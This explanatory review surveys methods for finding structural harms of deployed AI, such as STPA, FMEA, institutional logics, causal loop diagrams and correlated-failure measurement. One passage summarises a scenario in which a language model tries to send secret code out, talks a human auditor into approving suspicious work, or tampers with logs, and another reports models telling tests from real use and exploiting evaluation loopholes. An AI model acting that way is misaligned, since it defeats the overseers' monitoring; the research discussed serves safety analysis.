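The alerts miss more patients when there are fewer readings. With fewer rounds, nurses also find fewer of the patients the alerts missed, and the report omits the ones they don't find. The alerts therefore seem to improve from 84% to 93% while the number of emergencies rises fivefold. The managers might reasonably conclude that they can cut the rounds again. Replacing the managers would not help much, since their successors would read the same report.

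The most urgent design change is to make the report start from emergencies, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care, and record whether an alert or a round had given any warning. Managers would then see emergencies rise from 5 to 25. The software should also stop treating a lack of readings as a sign that a patient is well. If a patient has had no reading for four hours, it should display "no recent reading" and prompt a nurse to take one.

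The hospital could also let the nurse in charge restore four-hour rounds without asking the managers. The reduced schedule could lapse after three months, or whenever the software or the mix of patients changes, unless the managers renew it. The hospital could try the reduced schedule on one ward first. It could also switch the alerts off for an occasional shift, with extra staff present, to check that nurses can still find deteriorating patients.

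Kroll and colleagues would prefer a design in which the hazard cannot arise. Wearable sensors that send readings continuously would come closer, because the alerts would no longer depend on the rounds. But a pulse sensor won't detect that a patient has become confused, and the hospital would now also depend on the sensors' supplier. The reviewers would have to redraw the map and repeat the analysis. All of these changes except the new report use up some of the nursing time the managers wanted to save. STPA shows this conflict, but the hospital still has to decide how much nursing time to give up for the extra safety.

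### Trials on AI systems

The real case closest to the invented ward is one of three that Rismani and colleagues analysed. A Dutch hospital was developing a model to warn doctors that a premature baby might have late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, before they suspected it themselves. The model was running in the background for research, and doctors were not yet acting on its output. The lead analyst spoke to its developers, read their published paper and analysed how doctors would use it. She found three hazards in clinical use. Doctors could misunderstand the output, wrongly diagnose sepsis and prescribe antibiotics, or diagnose sepsis too late. From these she derived twelve unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the system raises so many needless alarms that doctors begin to ignore the alarms or turn them off, and so miss the true warnings.

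The map of clinical use covered the doctor, the laboratory, the patient and the warning system. The analysts left out nurses and parents to keep the map simple. Hospital managers weren't on it either, so the analysts could not have found a decision like the cut in rounds. The four steps don't guarantee a structural assessment if the map covers only direct patient care.

Another case was an automated insulin pump under development in Canada, in which a learning algorithm would set the dose. In the part of the analysis covering the pump's operation, the researchers found 17 unsafe control actions, all of which concerned too much or too little insulin. None related directly to social or ethical risks. The remaining case, on software that generates images from text, revealed more about organisations. The lead analyst interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, including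 artists who use such software. Her scenarios included an analyst who has too little time to review the training data before a launch date, and model developers who have no way to send questions to the people who assembled their data.

Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the sepsis model alone could find acceptable performance and still miss the risk that a doctor misreads an alarm. This is plausible, but they didn't run such an audit for comparison. The lead author conducted the analyses, her co-authors commented, and she checked the hazards against published research and with experts. These checks make the hazards credible, but they don't show that another analyst would have found the same ones. The researchers also chose cases partly because they could work closely with the development teams, which an outside reviewer often can't do.

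In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tested the method on a published scenario instead of a real system. In the scenario, an AI company uses a language model as a research assistant without knowing whether the model can be trusted. The model might try to send secret code out of the company, so other models, software checks and a human auditor monitor its work. Mylius started with 18 hazards from a threat model that he assumed the company already had. He then traced one hazard, that the model transmits sensitive data to outsiders, through four unsafe control actions.

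In one of the resulting scenarios, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays shutting the model down because the company wants to finish urgent research. The team lacks the authority to overrule the research leadership and persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough. In another, the model talks the human auditor into approving a suspicious piece of work, a difficulty that most machinery doesn't pose. The essay on Leveson's book makes the broader point that a capable AI system could act on any level of the map above it, for example by tampering with the logs its operators rely on.

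Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. He found causes that the earlier safety argument for the same scenario had not made explicit, but that argument was not meant to be exhaustive. He used no formal method to compare the two analyses and acknowledges that other systematic techniques might have led him to similar results. He recommends trying STPA on a real system with information from its developers.

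### Starting from failures instead

The main alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s. Analysts list the functions of a component or the steps of a process and ask how each could fail. They score every failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, for how likely it is to occur and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

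On the ward, analysts might score a missing alert 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, then multiply the scores to get 216. They would deal with the highest totals first. This ranking is useful to a busy team, and STPA has nothing equivalent. But the scores are only ranks, so multiplying them can mislead. For example, a mild failure that happens constantly, scored 3, 9 and 8, also gets 216.

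FMEA can identify part of the ward's problem. Analysts who listed "send an alert" as a function would probably list missing readings as a cause of failure. They would be less likely to list the managers' decision, because nothing fails when managers change a timetable. But FMEA can cover processes as well as parts, so an analyst who included "set the frequency of rounds" as a step could find the same hazard. STPA makes analysts more likely to find it because it requires them to ask who controls the nurses.

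*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to image-generating software. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or manage the release of such software. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with other models, and an artist's use of the product. Both methods uncovered social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, although neither was designed to find social and ethical problems. The researchers' later guideline describes STPA as the more structured way to find sources of harm, and better at taking account of how a company organises its development.

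Of these studies, this one comes closest to a direct comparison, but it can't settle which method finds more hazards. The same person led all six analyses with the same information, so whatever she noticed with one method could have influenced her use of the other. The researchers didn't measure agreement between analysts, and they say they did not carry out either method in full. A fair test would give the same system to several separate teams, assign each team a method at random, and have people who don't know the assignments judge which hazards are real. It would also need to count the hazards that only one method found, since a longer list may just contain more trivial entries.

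Practitioners' opinions are another kind of evidence. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They introduced the interviewees to both methods, recorded their first reactions, and concluded that either method could bring useful structure to risk assessment but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. In an earlier study that they cite, Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and reached a more negative conclusion, that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Neither study measured how many hazards anyone found.

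The reported time varies with the size of the task. In the image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, or 60 to 72 hours for all six analyses, not counting the workshops and interviews. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and estimated that an earlier analysis would have allowed the company to prevent at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight and concerns service reliability, not harm from AI. Mylius adds that someone already working in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. A hospital would also need people who understand nursing, software and management, and perhaps a sociologist.

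*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other industries for assessing catastrophic risks from AI. It rates STPA "encouraged", the lowest of its three grades, and gives higher grades to simpler tools such as scenario analysis and risk matrices. It advises companies to combine several techniques. In a structural review, reviewers could sensibly use STPA to find the interactions and a scoring method to decide which to investigate first, as long as they don't mistake the scores for measured probabilities.

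### How likely, and how far

STPA yields no probabilities, so the table of unsafe control actions for the ward doesn't show which of the six will happen most often. Mylius suggests prioritizing the actions that lead to the worst hazards. That helps when one hazard is clearly worse than the rest, but it helps less on the ward because all three hazards there can end in a death.

Adding probabilities afterwards is harder than it looks. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply small failure rates for separate components and find the result reassuring. On the ward with four-hour rounds, the alerts miss 20 patients in 100 and the rounds miss a quarter of those, so multiplying gives the correct figure of 5 emergencies. An analyst might correctly predict that eight-hour rounds will miss five in six of the patients whom the alerts miss, but if she leaves the alerts' miss rate at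 20%, she will expect about 17 emergencies. The invented ward has 25, because reducing the rounds also made the alerts worse. She would need a model in which one safeguard depends on the other, and she can at least use STPA to find where to draw that link.

Existing models, such as Bayesian networks, represent how the probability of one event depends on others, and analysts can update them as new evidence arrives. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the obstacles to using such methods for advanced AI. One obstacle is that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated probabilities. Another is that traditional methods from nuclear power and aerospace assume engineers can identify most failures in advance, which is unrealistic for systems that people use for a very wide range of tasks. The European Union's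 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the term covers.

Their report concerns catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and leaves out effects such as job losses and algorithmic bias. Many structural risks are easier to quantify than catastrophes because the harmful events are more common. A hospital that keeps the right records can count the cases in which nurses discovered a patient's deterioration too late, instead of asking a panel of experts to estimate how often it happens.

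Effects that spread across many organisations are harder for STPA to analyse. Analysts can extend the map upwards from the ward to the software supplier, the regulator and the courts, and ask what each can observe and change. Investigators have used a related method, CAST, to study the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, so the approach isn't confined to single companies. But an analyst at one hospital will rarely know which other hospitals use the same model, or have any authority over them. Careful analyses of single hospitals can therefore miss failures that the hospitals share, which the supplier or a regulator would be better placed to find.

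Some relationships don't fit the map. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every interaction as control and feedback leaves little room for collaboration and social influence. Competition is also hard to represent. Cover letters on Freelancer.com lost their value although no applicant directed the others. The platform controls the application form, so an analyst could put the platform at the top of the map and look for unsafe decisions there. The analyst could also write competitive pressure into a scenario, as Mylius did with the delayed shutdown. But STPA offers no way to find out how strong that pressure is, where it comes from, or why people in the organisation think it reasonable to give in to it.

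## Tracing the incentives and institutions behind a deployment

A map of controls shows who can change a decision but rarely explains why it was made. In one Dutch city, software called Avola helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. To analyse Avola with STPA, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked six people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups to correct a draft map (*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*). The municipal staff added the politicians who had commissioned Avola. The civil society staff added more ways for citizens to complain, and noted that the city's public register of algorithms couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers make their decisions. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them called the contact between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on the map.

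Besides knowing that politicians commissioned Avola, a reviewer needs to know what they hoped to gain, why they chose an outside contractor, and whether they expected to employ fewer caseworkers. Without those answers, the reviewer will struggle to judge how seriously the organisation takes its own safeguards. According to the register, for example, the city has assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights. But when de Troya and colleagues read the assessment, they found that the response to a question about error measures described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". They attributed this to a lack of expertise or resources.

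*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, because the pressures that cause the drift also affect how people carry out those processes. This presumably applies to structural reviews too. The argument relies on three technological disasters, which can't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoided disaster.

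### What counts as a good reason

In *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, published in February 2026, Atrisha Sarkar and Isam Faik propose a way to examine the reasons behind a deployment. They use a theory from organisational research about institutional logics, the norms and sources of legitimacy that make a decision seem reasonable to an organisation. The theory describes seven broad institutions, each with its own logic: family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation. Four of them matter most for the examples here:

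| Institution | What makes a decision legitimate | Who has authority | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Democratic participation | Bureaucracy | The good of the community |
| Market | Share price | Activist shareholders | Profit |
| Profession | Personal expertise | Professional association | Personal reputation |
| Corporation | The firm's position in its market | Top management | A larger firm |

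These types are simplified, and most organisations combine several of them. A university could justify tutoring software on professional grounds, because students learn more with it, or on market grounds, because rival universities already offer it. The justification affects later decisions about the software. If it turned out to teach badly but attract applicants, a university that had adopted it on professional grounds would have a reason to withdraw it, while one that had adopted it on market grounds would have a reason to keep it.

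Sarkar and Faik apply the theory to the decisions that shape how a generative AI system behaves, such as who rates its answers during training, which principles it should follow, and what the organisation that deploys it may change.

### Five components

The method has five components, and analysts carry the results of each one forward:

| Component | What analysts start with | What they produce |
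|---|---|---|
| Identify the logics | Records of decisions, documents, interviews | The main and secondary logics behind the decisions |
| Judge how the logics relate | Those logics, and evidence of how the organisation handles conflicts between them | A judgement on whether a second logic constrains decisions or the organisation only invokes it |
| Trace disruption outside | The logics behind the system, and those of the field it enters | A way in which the system could change the field, and the conditions for this |
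| Trace pressure from outside | Demands from regulators, competitors, professions and communities | A judgement on whether the organisation has changed its decisions in response |
| Map logics to harms | All the earlier results, plus contracts, policies and staffing decisions | The harms that remain after other logics have limited some of them |

Analysts can identify the logics in three ways. In pattern matching, they compare the organisation's practices with the simplified types. In pattern deduction, they choose terms that represent each logic, such as "value for money" for the market, and count them in the organisation's documents. In pattern induction, they interview and observe people without fixed categories, then derive the logics from what they find.

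The second component separates "hybrid" logics, where a second logic shapes decisions, from "hijacked" ones, where the organisation only borrows the second logic's language. Analysts first exclude decisions to which the second logic could not have applied, either because regulations rule it out or because it makes no sense, as with a public consultation on a numerical training setting. For the remaining decisions, they ask whether the second logic has lasted, whether it shapes core practices such as evaluation and accountability, and whether the organisation has a credible way to settle conflicts between the two logics. Sarkar and Faik give the example of a restaurant that employs disadvantaged young people under a government programme and has to both make money and provide the jobs year after year.

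The test builds on *Logics in Action*, McPherson and Sauder's study of a drug court. Professionals there variously prioritised punishment, rehabilitation, accountability to the community, or efficiency. They sometimes argued in one another's terms, which helped them reach consensus and get the court's work done. So borrowed language on its own is weak evidence of insincerity, and an organisation's documents may not be enough to tell sincere from insincere use.

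In the third component, analysts look for a logic that the AI system's makers and the outside field share. Universities, for example, follow academic norms but also compete for students, so a commercially designed system could strengthen the market reasoning they already use. Analysts then ask how well the field keeps its logics separate. Tenure and faculty control of the curriculum can keep revenue concerns from influencing academic decisions. Where such protections are weak, managers can more easily justify adopting AI as a way to improve their university's ranking.

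The fourth component instead traces how outside pressure affects the organisation. Analysts use interviews and public statements to find out whether a new law, a competitor's launch or a community's objection has changed how the organisation makes decisions. If it has, they treat the changed way of making decisions as a new hybrid logic.

The last component, which Sarkar and Faik call risk composition, has four steps:

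1. Analysts list every logic they found in the earlier components.
2. They assign each logic its typical risks and benefits. The paper has a table of risks for this. State logic, for example, carries risks of surveillance and control of information, and market logic carries risks of market manipulation and market failure.
3. They use a published classification of harms to turn the risks into a list of possible harms. Surveillance, for example, leads to loss of privacy and autonomy.
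4. They examine how the organisation actually deploys the system, and decide which harms the deployment makes likely and which ones another logic prevents. The harms that nothing prevents are the result.

### The tutoring system

Sarkar and Faik illustrate the method with a hypothetical public research university that wants more tutoring for its large undergraduate courses. The university signs a long contract for a tutoring system based on a language model. The vendor trains the model further on the university's records of past student support, controls the safety principles and tests, and may change the price later. The university can adjust the system's instructions and decide who has access. Before deployment, it relies on the vendor's safety reports and some basic tests of its own.

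A committee of administrators, technology staff and faculty leaders oversees the university's AI tutoring system, but students report problems directly to the vendor. The university says publicly that the system will complement human tutors, but in its internal plans it mentions savings on graduate students' labour. The graduate student association objects to the loss of work and to the use of past conversations between students and tutors as training data.

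Sarkar and Faik find two main logics. Tutoring follows the professional norms of teaching, while the university justifies the purchase by its need to stay competitive. They classify this as a hybrid, partly because the long contract makes the arrangement durable. They expect market reasoning to spread to other parts of the university, such as through a push to sell research services. They treat the association's objections as pressure from an outside community, which the university has not yet absorbed.

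They identify three harms: insecure work for graduate students, lower teaching standards, and the use of the tutors' past work without their agreement. They judge that the university can mitigate the harm to teaching standards because faculty members sit on the committee. The harms to graduate students' work and rights over their data remain because the university has not given the students a real say.

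### Weak points in the example

Sarkar and Faik present the case as a brief illustration and leave a study of a real deployment to future work, so the case is not evidence that the method predicts harm. It illustrates the reasoning analysts would have to use, some of which is weak.

They call their first step pattern deduction, which they define as analysing the text of documents, but they actually compare the university's decisions with the simplified types, which is pattern matching. The difference could change the result at a real university. Public announcements about supporting tutors would probably contain a lot of professional language, while internal plans about savings would contain more of the language of markets or corporations. An analyst who counted words would have to choose which documents to include and defend that choice.

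The judgement that the logics form a hybrid is harder to accept. A long contract shows that the university will have the same vendor for years, but not that teaching standards will influence how the university uses the software. The contract might even make acting on those standards costly. The other two reasons are no better. Market demands drove the deployment, which is offered as evidence that the logics are integrated, but this shows only that the market logic matters. The committee has the final say on deployment, but only within the terms of the contract, and the case includes no dispute that it has settled.

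The case also contains evidence for the opposite judgement. The university publicly describes the software as a complement to tutors while planning to save on their labour, much like the borrowed language that the second component should detect. Reviewers could look for a decision in which the university gave something up to follow professional norms. It would be good evidence of a hybrid if the committee had kept the software out of a course because students learned less with it, despite losing the savings. Reviewers should be suspicious if the committee had never refused anything in several years.

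Faculty seats on the committee are also weak evidence that teaching standards are safe. Other members could outvote the faculty, and the vendor decides how to train the system and which tests it has to pass. The committee would need at least independent results on student learning and the power to suspend the software before reviewers could count the harm as mitigated.

### Whether two analysts would agree

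Nobody appears to have tested whether two analysts who use the method on the same deployment reach the same result, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. Saving on labour could reflect market logic or corporate logic, and Sarkar and Faik use both labels. When they introduce the tutoring example to explain risk composition, they ask what would follow if its main logic were corporate, but in the full case the main logics are professional and market. They also describe academic norms as a branch of professional logic in one place and as community-based in another.

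Changing the label from corporate to market makes little difference to the harms, because the table lists insecure work under both. Some disagreements about labels therefore wouldn't affect the result, but this also suggests that the label contributes little. The internal plans already showed that graduate students might lose work.

Researchers could measure agreement by giving two analysts the same documents and having them label each decision separately. The percentage on which they agree could be misleading, because two people who label most decisions "market" will often agree by chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is:

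κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the two analysts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each analyst labels 80% of decisions "market" and 20% "professional". By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of decisions. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

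Because the table of risks assigns set harms to each logic, an analyst who finds a market logic will always list insecure work as a possible harm, whatever the deployment. The fourth step is supposed to correct for this, but it depends on the benefits of other logics, and the table has no column for benefits. The table also has no rows for academic or safety logic, although both appear in the instructions for risk composition. The text suggests risks and benefits for academic logic, but analysts would have to fill in the rest themselves.

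The analysis doesn't rely only on the table, though. Lower teaching standards and the tutors' rights over their past work are not in the table's row for the market. Both come from the facts of the case, the second directly from the students' complaint. But the final list of harms leaves out dependence on the vendor, even though the case involves a long contract, a price that may change and a vendor that controls the model. The analysis also treats professional logic only as a protection. It doesn't examine the risk, listed in the table, that professionals will shut others out of decisions, although in this case the faculty have seats on the committee and the graduate students do not.

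### What reviewers can take from it

The method's questions are more useful than its labels. An analyst with a control map of the university would find that the committee can restrict the software and the vendor can change it. She would have less reason to compare the university's public statements with its plans for savings, or to ask the graduate student association what it had already lost. These steps could reveal what Kilian calls antecedent structural causes before those causes affect the software.

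They also lead reviewers to ask whether the software replaces tutors or helps them. Sarkar and Faik suggest that the harm to graduate students could be smaller if tutors decide when to use the software and it becomes part of their training. Reviewers can check this against timetables and budgets without naming an institutional logic.

Reviewers need to be more careful with the component on outside disruption. Almost every university competes for students, so almost every commercial AI system will share a market logic with it. The example leaves out the steps by which buying a tutoring system would lead a university to sell research services. Reviewers should describe such steps before they report this kind of risk.

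### Causal loop diagrams

A causal loop diagram describes those steps better. It consists of variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A closed loop of arrows with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, which means it amplifies any change. A loop with an odd number is balancing, which means it counteracts the change.

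*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) uses a simple diagram of lending based on credit scores. In the diagram, a reinforcing loop helps borrowers build credit. Once a balancing loop takes effect for some groups, the reinforcing loop can begin to make it harder for them to build credit at all.

Katsamakas, Pavlov and Saklad (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions*, drew a diagram of a typical university with 15 reinforcing feedback loops and 3 balancing ones. In the most important loop, investment in teaching helps students learn and find jobs, which improves the university's reputation, enrolment and revenue, and so pays for more investment. If the university cuts costs in ways that harm teaching, the same loop runs in reverse, and using AI to make the cuts speeds up the decline. The researchers based the diagram on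 published research and their own expertise, and did not test it on data from a university.

A similar diagram can show the vendor dependence missing from the harms in the tutoring case. The more the university uses the software, the fewer hours graduate students spend tutoring (minus). The fewer hours they tutor, the more it would cost the university to leave the vendor, because fewer people have the experience to take over (minus). The more it would cost to leave, the more the vendor can charge (plus). The university could replace more tutors to pay the higher price (plus), which would make the loop reinforcing, or use the software less (minus), which would make it balancing. The contract and the university's budget rules would help reviewers decide which response is more likely.

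Such a diagram is only a set of hypotheses. *Reimagining the Intensive Care Unit as a Complex Adaptive System* warns that an arrow is not evidence of causation, and that analysts should compare the proposed links with observed data where possible. Two groups could also draw different loops for the same system, so diagrams don't guarantee that analysts will agree. But a specific link in a diagram, such as a fall in tutoring hours, is easier to check than a claim that a university has a market logic.

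### Evidence from a hospital

Researchers have used causal loop diagrams to study a deployed predictive system. In 2017 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a score that estimates each patient's risk of an unplanned return after discharge, but its use later declined. *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Sperber, Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops, each with 5 to 10 staff, held to find out why. The staff drew loops, which the researchers combined into one diagram and reviewed with some of the participants.

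The diagram included an incentive that a map of the ward could easily have left out. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme, penalises hospitals with too many readmissions, so managers promoted the score and trained staff to use it. But if the score worked, readmissions and penalties would fall, and the managers would lose interest. Staff turnover, the COVID-19 pandemic and pressure to shorten hospital stays also drew attention away from the score.

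Staff might have kept using the score if they had seen it help their patients, but the benefit was hard to see. Sperber and colleagues turned the diagram into a simulation with this equation at its centre:

readmissions avoided per discharge = *u* × *a* × *e*

Here *u* is the probability that staff use an alert, *a* is the share of discharges with an alert, and *e* is the effectiveness of what staff do in response. Suppose staff use 20% of alerts, 15% of discharges have an alert, and their response works a third of the time. If every patient with an alert would otherwise have returned, the score prevents one readmission in every 100 discharges. Few doctors would notice so small an effect, especially since the discharging team often doesn't treat patients who return.

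In one run of the simulation, the researchers reduced the number of avoided readmissions that staff needed to see from 100 a month to 3.5. Staff then stayed interested in the score after managers had lost interest. Because the researchers assumed these values and kept the equations as close as possible to the diagram, the simulation shows only that the staff's explanation is consistent, not that it is correct. The study covers one hospital and examines the decline in use, not harm. Some of the decline may have been harmless, since case managers said they had learned to recognise high-risk patients without the alert.

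*Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of Duke workshops that reviewers could copy. The workshops concerned scores that warn of deteriorating patients at two hospitals in the same health system, where nurses had earlier ignored alerts from one such score 86% of the time. In the first session, staff listed what affects the use of the scores. In the second, they drew graphs of how each factor had changed and how they hoped or feared it would change. In the third, they corrected a draft loop diagram. The sessions are complete, but the researchers are still analysing the results. The workshops included only staff and asked about use, whereas reviewers looking for structural risk could ask about harm and invite the people who bear it.

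Before deployment, when there is no behaviour to explain yet, reviewers can use scenario exercises. They imagine a plausible future and work through who would do what, step by step. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) does this for electricity grids and social welfare, using one type of diagram for the AI agents and another for the sequence of events. The scenarios are invented, so they show how a harm could arise but not how likely it is.

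No one has yet shown that Sarkar and Faik's method or these alternatives can find structural harms that an ordinary review would miss. Causal loop diagrams have the better record because staff have at least used them to explain a system they worked with. A reviewer of the tutoring system could ask why the university bought it, draw the loops that those reasons might create, and first test the link that is easiest to disprove. If the university can still find enough experienced tutors within one term, the loop of growing dependence on the vendor breaks at that link.

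## Measuring structural effects after deployment

Reviewers can test some of their predictions before launch. On the invented hospital ward, they could delete a few readings from a patient's record and see whether the software still treated the patient as stable. But they could not test whether managers would cut the nurses' rounds after six months of reliable alerts. People's responses to a system, the slow loss of staff skills, and errors shared by several organisations become visible only after deployment.

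Tests before launch have also become less reliable as a guide to how the models themselves behave. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes the role of the deployed-system evaluator, a person or body that assesses a system in use in its actual setting, especially important.

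### The data an evaluator needs

A baseline is easy to lose because it has to be measured before a system is adopted. If a hospital starts using a tool that finds polyps without first measuring how often its doctors find them unaided, it can't get that figure later, because working with the tool may have changed how well the doctors do without it. An evaluator who arrives too late can compare the hospital with a similar one that doesn't have the tool, but the two may differ in other ways.

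Evaluators also need logs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends that each record link a task and the exact version of the system to the information it retrieved, the tools it used, any human intervention, the effects outside the system and any later correction. The logs should also record exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, because evaluators need it to calculate a failure rate.

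Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving tests in California, where companies report each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Four companies reported 479 such events between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total events than by events per mile. Trends in rates also need careful analysis. A simple analysis suggested that Waymo's events per mile were falling by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as that analysis assumed. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the decline from no change.

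Logs often end with the system's output, so an evaluator also needs to know what happened to patients or applicants afterwards, including those the system never selected. Some effects appear only in data from more than one deployer. An employer can see whom it rejected, but not whether every other employer rejected the same person. Legal access to such data is a matter for outside reviewers and public bodies.

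### When every system fails the same person

A job applicant needs only one employer to say yes. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If the employers' errors are independent, 0.1% of suitable applicants are rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If their errors are identical, all three reject the same 10%. Among 10,000 suitable applicants, 10 would be rejected by all three in the first case and 1,000 in the second. An audit of any one employer would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

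For *k* systems, an evaluator can measure correlated failure by comparing two rates:

rate expected if errors are independent = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ

observed rate = people whom all *k* systems fail / people whom all *k* systems assess

Here *f*₁ is the share of people whom the first system fails, *f*₂ the share whom the second fails, and so on. The observed rate can't exceed the lowest of these shares, because anyone whom every system fails is someone the best system fails. If the rate is close to that limit, nearly everyone whom the best system fails is also failed by all the others.

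*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied this comparison to nine commercial services that recognise speech, facial emotion or the sentiment of a text. On a set of 2,000 speech recordings, the services of Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. Multiplying these rates gives 2.7%, but all three services failed on 12.9%. The rate at which all services failed together exceeded the product of their individual failure rates on all eleven datasets.

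The ratio of the two rates can mislead. On another speech dataset, the services failed on 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3% of recordings, and all three failed on the same recording about 0.2% of the time. That is roughly 200 times the rate expected if they failed independently, but still only 2 recordings in 1,000. Evaluators should report the difference between the rates as well as the ratio.

Improving one service did little to fix the cases that every service got wrong. When a service became more accurate from one year to the next, cases that both of its rivals also failed made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. On one dataset, Amazon's sentiment service fixed 78 such cases between 2020 and 2021 and newly failed on 78 others. So a vendor's announcement of higher accuracy is poor evidence that fewer cases fail on every service. The services were in commercial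 use, but the data came from standard test sets, so these results don't show how often real customers found that none of the services worked for them.

Systems can fail together more often than the product of their individual failure rates without sharing a flaw, because some cases are harder for all of them. Toups and colleagues model this by dividing cases into a difficult and an easy group and assuming that the systems err independently within each. In the hiring example, suppose one applicant in five is difficult to judge. Each employer wrongly rejects 40% of these applicants and 2.5% of the rest, which still averages 10%. All three employers would then reject about 1.3% of applicants, 13 times the product, without sharing a model, data or a vendor. To fit the commercial services with this model, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of the cases were some 3.5 times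 as hard as average, which they consider extreme. They think difficulty explains part of the pattern. They also suspect that shared data and components contribute, but could not test this because the companies disclose so little.

Human decisions can be as alike as those of AI models. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists tended to be right and wrong on the same images even more than two AI models did. An evaluator should therefore compare a system's joint failures with those of the decisions it replaced, and not only with the rate expected if failures were independent. The dermatologists' pattern did not differ significantly by skin tone. The models' joint failures exceeded the independent rate most for the darkest skin, which an average over all patients would have hidden.

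### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from actual use comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data-sharing agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

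For each application, an algorithm either recommended the applicant or did not, and Bommasani and colleagues consider applicants without a recommendation very likely to be rejected. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, the algorithms did not recommend the applicant in 41.8% of applications. If the decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3% of the people who applied to four positions would have received no recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact baseline, calculated from each position's rejection rate, and the observed share exceeded it for every number of applications.

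Employers rarely used the same model, though 42 models served more than one company. More often, different employers' models scored applicants on the same data, because pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days. An applicant who did badly at the games once could have that result used in applications to other employers for most of a year.

The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the independent baseline. This supports the idea that a shared vendor makes outcomes more alike, but the comparison is imperfect because the economists wrote the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers with no shared vendor would tend to reject the same weak applicants.

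Bommasani and colleagues then asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models, but people don't apply for every position. When the researchers drew positions from those that similar applicants had applied to, it took 25 applications per person to bring the share with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent of one another. The researchers had no separate measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how many of the rejections were mistakes.

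### Whether different models help

An employer that chooses a different model from its competitors may still share their failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Employers who each buy the best model available may therefore end up with similar mistakes.

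The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose interviewees at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, and no real employer used these ratings.

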